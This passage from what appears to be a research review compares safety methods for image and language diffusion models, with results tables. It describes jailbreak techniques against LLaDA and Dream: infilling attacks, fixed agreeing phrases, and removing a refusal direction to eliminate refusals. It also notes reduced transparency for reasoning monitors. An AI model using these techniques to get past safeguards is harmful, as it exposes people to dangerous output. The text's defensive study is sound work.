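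Newer methods try to push only when necessary. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, estimate at each step how strongly an unwanted concept is present:

presence = ‖prompt − blank‖² − ‖prompt − unsafe‖²

Each word again stands for a noise prediction. The value is positive when the prompt's prediction lies closer to the unsafe prediction than to the blank one. The method combines the current value with those from earlier steps. If the result exceeds a threshold, the sampler makes the smallest change that brings it back to the threshold. This change is a projection onto a flat boundary, so one formula computes it without a search. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply the change by a factor above 1 to make removal more reliable.

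They compared it with other guidance methods and with five methods that change the weights. The table includes three of these five: ESD fine-tunes the model, RECE edits some of its layers directly, and MACE does both. The last column measures how far images for 1,000 harmless captions moved from those of the original model:

| | P4D: unsafe | MMA-Diffusion: unsafe | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
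| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| *Guidance and prompt changes* | | | |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 78.8% | 88.5% | 62.6 |
| SAFREE | 52.9% | 61.1% | 55.8 |
| Negative prompt | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| *Changed weights* | | | |
| RECE | 37.7% | 69.5% | 58.4 |
| ESD | 15.2% | 24.2% | 53.4 |
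| MACE | 15.9% | 12.7% | 67.5 |

The plain negative prompt beat Safe Latent Diffusion by a wide margin, the reverse of the 2022 result, possibly because this negative prompt named only terms for nudity, while Safe Latent Diffusion's standard list spreads its guidance over 20 kinds of harm. The test prompts are also much harder than those in I2P.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) supplements existing safeguards. At each step, it compares the direction that would remove unsafe content with the direction that would preserve the rest of the prompt. If the two overlap too much, it makes no extra correction. When combined with SAFREE, it reduced the share of unsafe images on MMA-Diffusion from 60.1 to 16.7 per cent and added 0.16 seconds per image.

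In November, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that also chooses where in the picture to act. Once the prompt's direction aligns with the unsafe concept, the method uses the network's attention to find the affected regions and steers each one towards a harmless counterpart, for example from "naked body" to "clothed person". On MMA-Diffusion, 15.4 per cent of its images were still fully unsafe. Three quite different methods now produce about one unsafe image in six on this set. Concept Removal Guidance did much better on the newer models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where 1.6 and 2.4 per cent of images were unsafe. But even without a safeguard, these models produced unsafe images for fewer than half of the prompts, probably because researchers had tuned the prompts on older models.

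Kil and colleagues also found that the classifiers usually used to measure safety, such as NudeNet, often count an image as safe when the safeguard has reduced it to noise. They therefore had a vision-language model sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt. It agreed with human judges in 83 per cent of cases. On Ring-A-Bell, RECE produced no fully unsafe images, but 46 per cent of its images were irrelevant.

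Most published tests concentrate on nudity, which turns out to be the easiest category. Kil and colleagues took the 60 most toxic I2P prompts in each of the seven categories and measured the share of images that were relevant and not fully unsafe:

| | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Illegal activity | Hate | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 68% | 37% | 43% | 32% | 25% | 35% |
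| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 87% | 68% | 5% | 42% | 30% | 40% |
| SAFREE | 83% | 73% | 37% | 35% | 43% | 55% |
| SAFREE with safe denoiser | 90% | 83% | 38% | 38% | 43% | 58% |
| Kil and colleagues' method | 98% | 88% | 58% | 47% | 67% | 74% |

Even the best method failed on more than half of the prompts about illegal activity, although partly unsafe images were counted as acceptable. Illegal activity varies more in appearance than nudity does, and a drug deal may look like two people talking in an alley. When SAFREE had to avoid all seven categories at once, its average fell from 55 to 42 per cent, largely because more images were irrelevant.

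### How guidance damages harmless images

Steering away from unsafe content at every step distorts images that would have been safe anyway. When Kil and colleagues removed the test for whether to intervene, their method's average fell from 74 to 64 per cent, and the images matched their prompts less well. A classifier can also determine when to intervene. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses the gradient of a nudity detector, and in its example, a picture of "a smiling girl" hardly changed as the guidance strength rose.

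Choosing the right time to steer does not help if the wanted and unwanted images overlap. Someone who asks for a medieval battle wants swords and perhaps wounded soldiers, so steering away from "violence" also steers away from what they asked for. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that the safe denoiser has this problem. Its practical version responds to how close an image is to unsafe examples, but does not account for whether the image is even closer to safe ones. In tests on artificial data, it therefore weakened or lost permitted groups of samples near forbidden ones. Their alternative keeps a sample if it is sufficiently more typical of the wanted distribution than of the unwanted one. This requires a model of each distribution and several candidates per image.

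The evidence is mixed on whether steering a model away from one concept harms its output for related ones. Choi and colleagues told the model to avoid Van Gogh's style and then asked for pictures in the styles of four other painters. GPT-4o, acting as judge, identified the right painter in 90 per cent of the original model's images and 74 per cent of those made with a negative prompt. Human judges identified the right painter in 80 per cent of the original model's images and 82 per cent of those made with a negative prompt, but in 72 per cent of those made with Dynamic Negative Guidance.

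The usual quality test, Fréchet distance on everyday captions, would miss much of this damage because those captions are far from anything a safeguard should block. *OVERT* (2025) offers a more relevant test, with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones.

### Filters and changes to the weights

A prompt filter is the alternative that uses the least compute, since it can reject a request before the model generates anything. It works poorly if it only looks for bad words. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 1.5 per cent of the I2P prompts, although 39 per cent of the images generated from them were classified as inappropriate. Guidance complements a prompt filter because it also acts on requests that look harmless.

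A filter on finished images judges the picture itself, regardless of how the user worded the prompt. Most of these comparisons count an image as unsafe if NudeNet gives it a score above 0.6, so a filter that withheld every such image would get the best possible score, zero. But the user gets nothing when an image is withheld. If all the MMA-Diffusion prompts were equally risky, Stable Diffusion would need about 20 attempts on average to produce an image that passes, compared with 1.2 when using Concept Removal Guidance.

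Guidance makes an image filter less disruptive but can't replace it, because the guided sampler doesn't check the final picture. Schramowski and colleagues recommend using both for sensitive applications, such as those for children. Kim and colleagues also present their method as an addition to filters, and note that the unsafe images used to train a filter can serve as examples for the safe denoiser.

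Removing a concept from the weights takes more work and can do more damage. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that one form of further training cut the number of exposed body parts detected in images for the I2P prompts from 646 to 15, but warns that such strict suppression may affect related harmless subjects. Changing the weights isn't reliably safer than guidance either, as the table from Choi and colleagues shows. Every kind of safeguard tested here still sometimes fails against prompts designed to evade it.

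Changing the weights has an advantage over guidance because the change stays in place when someone else runs the model. A negative prompt or a safety term exists only in the sampler's code, and anyone who downloads the original weights can use a sampler without it. Filters have the same weakness. Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, but in 2022 Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated images the filter would have withheld, apparently without restrictions.

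Leaving unsafe pictures out of the training data also protects a model that others will run, though not completely. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered sexual content out of its training data, yet the model still linked some nationalities with nudity more often than version 1.4 did with Safe Latent Diffusion. Combining filtering with Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than either alone. This combination has a limit, because guidance relies on what the model has learned about unsafe content. If a model had never learned what violence looks like, guidance using the word "violence" could not steer it away from violent images.

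A company that runs the model on its own servers can combine guidance with both kinds of filter, since users have no access to the sampler. A developer who publishes the weights can't rely on guidance or either filter, so any lasting protection has to come from the model's training data or its weights.

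## Refusal and harm avoidance in diffusion language models

Most image generators attempt whatever the user requests, so their safeguards have to change the picture or withhold it. Developers instead train chat models to refuse, for example by answering a request for help with a crime with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The sampler produces this sentence like any other text, so a method that steers the sampler can cause or prevent a refusal.

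### How a refusal begins

The first few tokens of an autoregressive model's response largely determine whether it refuses. A response that starts with "I'm sorry" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that starts with "Sure" as an answer. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the model's predictions for these first few tokens, a weakness they called shallow alignment. If the response doesn't start with a refusal, the training does little to stop the model from completing the answer.

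A masked diffusion sampler need not commit the first words of an answer first. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, therefore measured the effects of timing and position separately in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. When the models refused, "sorry" and "can't" typically became the top candidates within the first 8 per cent of denoising steps, at positions in the first 2 to 8 per cent of the answer.

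To test whether these early tokens cause the outcome, they fixed a short phrase of refusal or agreement in a 128-token answer before denoising began and let the model fill in the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to an answer an automated judge rated unsafe. The base models have had no instruction training and seldom refuse on their own.

| | No phrase | At the start | An eighth in | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
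|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusing phrase* | | | | | | |
| LLaDA, base | 86.3 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| Dream, base | 66.5 | 10.9 | 24.6 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 60.4 |
| *Agreeing phrase* | | | | | | |
| LLaDA, instruction-trained | 1.3 | 93.9 | 71.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 | 29.7 |
| Dream, instruction-trained | 1.9 | 74.1 | 31.6 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A phrase has the most effect at the start of an answer, but in LLaDA it still has a large effect near the end. A refusing phrase three quarters of the way through halved the base model's unsafe answers. Dream was much less sensitive to late phrases. One of LLaDA's answers opened with a refusal but gave harmful instructions after the agreeing phrase. A filter that checks only the opening words would have let this answer through.

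Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found that safety training is shallow in diffusion models too. They compared the predictions of LLaDA's base and instruction-trained versions as the sampler filled in a harmful answer. The predictions differed strongly in the earliest steps but quickly became similar, whether the sampler filled positions from left to right, by confidence or at random.

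### Committing a refusal before it fades

A diffusion model can come close to refusing and then answer anyway. Wang and colleagues compiled a list of refusal words by comparing each model's predictions before and after instruction training. In 98 per cent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, one of these words was the top candidate for one of the first 16 positions at some point during denoising, but the sampler committed such a word in only 4 per cent. Refusal words were top candidates for about 7 denoising steps on average in unsafe answers, compared with 21 in safe ones. The 98 per cent figure probably overstates how often LLaDA was close to refusing, because the list includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide".

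Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, fixes a refusal word before the signal fades. During the first eight denoising steps, it adds up the probabilities of all the refusal words at each of the first eight positions. It does the same for ten words that suggest compliance, such as "sure" and "step". It then commits the likeliest refusal word at a position if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

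- the refusal words' total probability reaches a threshold, which is 0.006 for LLaDA;
- this total exceeds that of the compliance words by at least 0.001;
- at least one refusal word is among the ten likeliest tokens.

The method commits at most two words per answer in this way. Suppose the refusal words at the second position have a total probability of 0.04 and the compliance words 0.03, while unrelated words share the remaining 0.93. If this lasts for three steps, the method can commit "sorry", which the ordinary sampler would probably have passed over. The calculation uses probabilities the network has already produced, so it needs no extra network runs.

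The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to three sets of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on two harmless tasks. The infilling attack, DIJA, gives the model a harmful text with gaps to fill.

| | LLaDA | LLaDA with early commitment | Dream | Dream with early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe answers* | | | | |
| StrongREJECT | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
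| HarmBench | 28.8 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| HarmBench, infilling attack | 40.5 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 12.8 |
| *Accuracy* | | | | |
| GSM8K (maths) | 54.7 | 54.4 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| AG News (sorting news by topic) | 82.3 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 87.3 |

The method roughly halved Dream's unsafe answers on HarmBench, but cut LLaDA's by only about a fifth. It lowered LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 48 to 36 per cent against an attack in which another AI model keeps rewriting the request. Two people who read the answers to the infilling attack on JailbreakBench counted 14 and 12 unsafe answers out of 100 without the method, and 7 and 8 with it, so the improvement doesn't depend on the automated judge.

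The accuracy scores are a poor measure of unnecessary refusals, because maths problems and news headlines seldom resemble harmful requests. The threshold of 0.006 is low enough that harmless questions that do resemble them, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", could trigger the method. Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

### Steering the internal state

A network represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Activation steering changes these lists along a fixed direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases. In 2024, researchers found that a single direction largely controls refusal in autoregressive models. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues found one in diffusion models too (*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

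Removing this direction from LLaDA's internal state throughout denoising reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 97 per cent to zero, and the share of its answers that a judge classed as safe from 99 to 16 per cent. Like guidance on text, the removal had most effect in the early denoising steps, and removing the direction only in the first block worked about as well as removing it in every block. Removing a direction computed from English prompts also stopped refusals in Chinese, but LLaDA's direction had no effect on the autoregressive Llama 3.

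Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, push the internal state towards refusal instead. They use one direction to measure risk and another to reduce it. The risk direction is the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. The steering direction is the average difference between refusing and complying with the same request. At each step, the program computes

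strength = (risk score − threshold) / width, limited to between 0 and 1

and shifts the masked positions along the steering direction by that amount, times a constant. If the risk score lies below the threshold, nothing changes. If it lies halfway through the transition range, the shift has half its full size.

Steering cannot change a harmful token that the sampler has already committed, so Lee and colleagues add remasking. After the first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the answer is unsafe. If it is, the program remasks the whole block and masks 80 per cent of the user's prompt. The model then fills in both while the steering continues. Masking the prompt removes much of the wording that an attack depends on.

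They compared this with two other defences. One is a written reminder to refuse harmful requests. The other, DiffuGuard, adds randomness to the early choice of which tokens to commit, then checks finished blocks and regenerates suspicious parts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on JailbreakBench, averaged over two automated judges:

| | Infilling attack | Persuasive rewording | Misleading introduction | Average |
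|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLaDA-8B* | | | | |
| No defence | 85.5 | 6.2 | 32.7 | 41.4 |
| Written reminder | 88.4 | 0.2 | 63.7 | 50.7 |
| DiffuGuard | 76.5 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 33.5 |
| Steering and remasking | 63.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 22.7 |
| *Dream-7B* | | | | |
| No defence | 35.8 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Written reminder | 35.5 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| DiffuGuard | 56.7 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 42.2 |
| Steering and remasking | 36.0 | 15.8 | 0.2 | 17.3 |

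Steering with remasking nearly halved the average attack success rate on LLaDA, but the infilling attack still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time. Steering with remasking barely helped Dream, where the written reminder worked better and needed no access to the model's internals. DiffuGuard helped LLaDA but made Dream much worse. Between 68 and 97 per cent of Dream's outputs under DiffuGuard were broken (empty, repetitive or full of stray characters). Lee and colleagues ran DiffuGuard with its default settings, which may not suit Dream.

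Remasking contributed more to the defence than steering. With the full defence, the infilling attack on LLaDA succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time. Removing steering raised this to 73.5 per cent, and removing the classifier that triggers remasking raised it to 84 per cent, almost as high as with no defence. This protection does not depend on denoising, since an autoregressive server could do something similar by stopping after 32 tokens, deleting them and starting again with an altered prompt.

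On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the defence slightly increased refusals for LLaDA and reduced them from 33 to 24 per cent for Dream. However, any direct attempt at an answer counts as compliance on this test, even an irrelevant one. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the model has to guess most of the prompt again and may answer a different question, which would still count as compliance. Accuracy on maths and factual questions stayed about the same, except for a drop on GSM8K for LLaDA. The defence increased computation by about 20 per cent.

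### Training a model to stop at any position

Jeung and colleagues' method, A2D, trains a model to refuse at any position in an answer. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to produce whole refusals, which mainly affects the beginning of an answer. A2D changes the weights, so it isn't inference-time control, but it affects what others can achieve by controlling the sampler.

The training program masks a random share of a harmful answer's tokens, as usual in masked diffusion, but the network learns to predict the end-of-text token at every masked position instead of the missing words. For safe answers, it still learns to restore the original words. Because the share of masks varies, the training covers harmful texts that are almost blank as well as texts with only a few words missing. Jeung and colleagues used 30,000 examples, with these percentages of unsafe answers on HarmBench:

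| | LLaDA | LLaDA with A2D | Dream | Dream with A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 14.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| Request hidden inside another task | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Fixed opening words | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
| Infilling attack | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

Further training on ordinary refusals lowered the infilling attack's success rate on LLaDA only from 82.9 to 79.6 per cent. A2D's improvement therefore comes from teaching the model to stop anywhere, not just from more safety training. In a harder test, each model received a nearly complete harmful text with one sentence missing. The success rate was close to zero for every model trained with A2D, while all the other versions of Dream completed the text more than 60 per cent of the time.

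The order of filling made little difference to the infilling attack, but it mattered for requests rewritten by another AI model. With A2D, LLaDA answered 22.5 per cent of these unsafely when it wrote strictly from left to right, and 12.5 per cent when it filled positions by confidence. Models with small blocks write largely from left to right, so they may benefit less from A2D.

A2D reduced general ability only slightly. LLaDA's average on general knowledge fell from 66.6 to 66.2 and its maths score from 41.4 to 40.6, while coding improved. With A2D, the models also complied with every harmless prompt in XSTest. On 70 long prompts that sound harmful but are not, compliance fell from 55.7 to 47.1 per cent for LLaDA but rose from 45.7 to 54.3 per cent for LLaDA-1.5, a later version. A2D did not have the highest compliance for LLaDA or Dream, although the paper's text describes it as the highest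 across models.

The operator can also use the end-of-text probability to detect harmful requests. For openly harmful requests, it is high at the first masked position from the first denoising step, so a server can reject the request after a single run of the network. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 refused harmful requests six times as fast, and the server wrongly rejected 1.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. With subtler requests, the probability rises only when the text turns harmful, and the model then stops partway through.

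### Filtering by value in autoregressive models

A sampler can also keep checking an autoregressive model's output for harm after the opening, without changing the model's weights. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability V that the finished answer will be safe, given the text so far. This network is a value function, like those that guide resampling. At each step, the sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model and keeps the first for which V is at least c, a threshold the developer sets. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest V.

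Other methods multiply every token's probability by exp(λV), which alters the text even when it is already safe. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, with V at 0.7 for the first and 0.9 for the second. At λ = 2, reweighting lowers the first word's probability to 0.73. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 leaves it at 0.8 because both words pass. If V were 0.1 for the first word and 0.6 for the second, the filter would remove the first word, while reweighting would still give it a probability of 0.6.

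Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If p is the probability that the model's answer to a prompt is safe, the share of safe answers it disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) · average of (1 − p) / p

where the average covers prompts that received safe answers. With p = 0.9 for every prompt and a threshold of 0.3, the limit is 0.43 · 0.11, or about 5 per cent. The proof needs exact values of V. For estimated values, they choose the threshold using a separate set of safe answers, which restores a guarantee on the rate of interference for similar prompts.

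The table shows the percentage of harmless answers on three sets of prompts:

| | No control | Value filter | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 88.5 |

The filter removed between about half and three quarters of the harmful answers. Its answers were about as helpful as those from the other steering methods, or more so, and closer to what the model would have written without control. The comparison may favor the filter because the researchers ran reweighting at its weakest tested setting, which they chose to match the filter's threshold. Llama 3.1 8B both provided the safety labels for training the value function and judged the results, so the filter may have learned Llama's mistakes. A separate scorer can reveal the same problem in resampling.

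The guarantee protects safe answers from unnecessary changes, but it is much weaker for harmful answers. Even with exact values, a threshold of 0.3 only ensures at least a 30 per cent chance of a safe ending, and the rule for when every candidate fails can let that chance drop lower.

### Scores that disagree between papers

Three of the diffusion papers tested the infilling attack on JailbreakBench, and their percentages of unsafe answers without any defence are very different:

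| | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 85.5 | 35.8 |
| Jeung and colleagues | 87.5 | 91.3 |

The defences can't be ranked across papers when the undefended rates differ this much. Early commitment lowered LLaDA's rate from 8 to 6 per cent, only two fewer unsafe answers out of 100, so the 6 per cent doesn't show that it works better than steering and remasking, which left the rate at 63 per cent. The judge does not explain LLaDA's low score in Wang and colleagues' tests, because two human readers rated only 12 to 14 per cent of the answers unsafe. The undefended rates probably differ because the research teams built the attack's texts or ran the sampler differently.

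For Dream, however, the result depends heavily on the judge. Lee and colleagues' figure of 35.8 per cent is the average of 64.3 per cent from one automated judge and 7.3 per cent from the other. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's autoregressive Gemma models, reports a similar problem. Its two judges agreed in 96.2 per cent of cases on whether a model had refused. Their agreement on whether an answer was harmful was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, especially if a small model writes nonsense.

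The diffusion tests cover a narrow range of models and attackers. LLaDA and Dream are research models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens. Most attacks were fixed in advance or adapted only the wording of the request. An attacker who knows which refusal words, internal directions or classifiers a defence relies on could try to avoid them, and the published results provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against such an attacker.

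### The same controls in an attacker's hands

An operator who can fix tokens anywhere, reopen them and change the model's internal state during generation has several ways to prevent harm, but an attacker with the same access can cause it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, fixing a phrase at the start lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 86 to 8 per cent in one version of LLaDA, while fixing different words in the same way raised it from 1 to 94 per cent in the other. Steering along directions in the model's internal state can also either prevent or cause harm. A classifier that steers a model away from toxic text can likewise steer it towards such text, as red-teamers have done with resampling.

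The attacker may have the advantage. Removing the refusal direction eliminated LLaDA's refusals, while steering towards refusal lowered the infilling attack's success rate by only ten percentage points. These experiments are not directly comparable, because the defence had to work against an active attack. Even so, an operator has to prevent every harmful answer, because an attacker needs only one to succeed.

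Autoregressive models share much of this weakness. Anyone who runs one can fix the opening words of its answer or remove its refusal direction. With a diffusion model, they can also fix text on both sides of a gap for the model to fill. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, fixed opening words alone already led to unsafe answers 64 to 70 per cent of the time, and the infilling attack raised this to 83 to 84 per cent.

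A2D is the best reply to the symmetry argument because it makes fixed tokens much less useful to an attacker. When the surrounding text is harmful, the model stops generating, regardless of the gap's position or the sampler's order. An operator can still, in principle, use infilling for harmless text. None of the usefulness tests involved infilling, so it is unclear how often A2D would fail to fill gaps in a crime novel or a legitimate security manual.

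Jeung and colleagues tested A2D only against attacks that work through text, not against any that edit the model's internal state. Someone who runs the sampler can override any token the model predicts, including a refusal, and someone with the weights can train them further. A2D is therefore strong protection for a hosted service that lets users supply partial answers, but there is no evidence that it would protect a model whose weights are public.

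If users of a hosted service can send only prompts, then only the operator can fix tokens, which removes most of the symmetry between them even without A2D. Value filters, steering and limits on which tools the model can call work only while the operator runs the sampler, as with image safeguards.

### DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2

The public safety evidence for DiffusionGemma is mostly general statements. Google's model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, reports "minimal policy violations" in tests without safety filters and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures and does not mention infilling attacks. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists repeated words and weaker reasoning among the model's limitations, but none related to safety.

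Safety results for autoregressive Gemma models are only a rough guide to how DiffusionGemma behaves. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports that attacks succeeded in 33.7 per cent of cases against Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent against Gemma 4, although Gemma 4's rate for misinformation was still 52.8 per cent. DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's weights, but its developers then trained it to denoise, and the study did not test whether Gemma 4's refusal behaviour persisted after this training.

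The findings on LLaDA and Dream may not carry over to DiffusionGemma either, because it can replace any token in the current block. A refusal word committed early could disappear in a later step unless the sampler kept restoring it. The same is true of an agreeing phrase, so it is unclear whether revision makes refusals more or less likely.

Operators may also find it harder to see how a diffusion model reaches an answer. Many safety arguments for current models rely on people or programs reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a post on an AI safety research forum, concludes that DiffusionGemma is less transparent than comparable autoregressive models, partly because its reasoning need not follow the order of the text.

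Anyone who downloads DiffusionGemma can change its sampler or internal state, while Inception can add safeguards to Mercury 2 that users cannot remove. How much attackers can control Mercury 2's generation depends on whether its interface lets them hold parts of the answer fixed.
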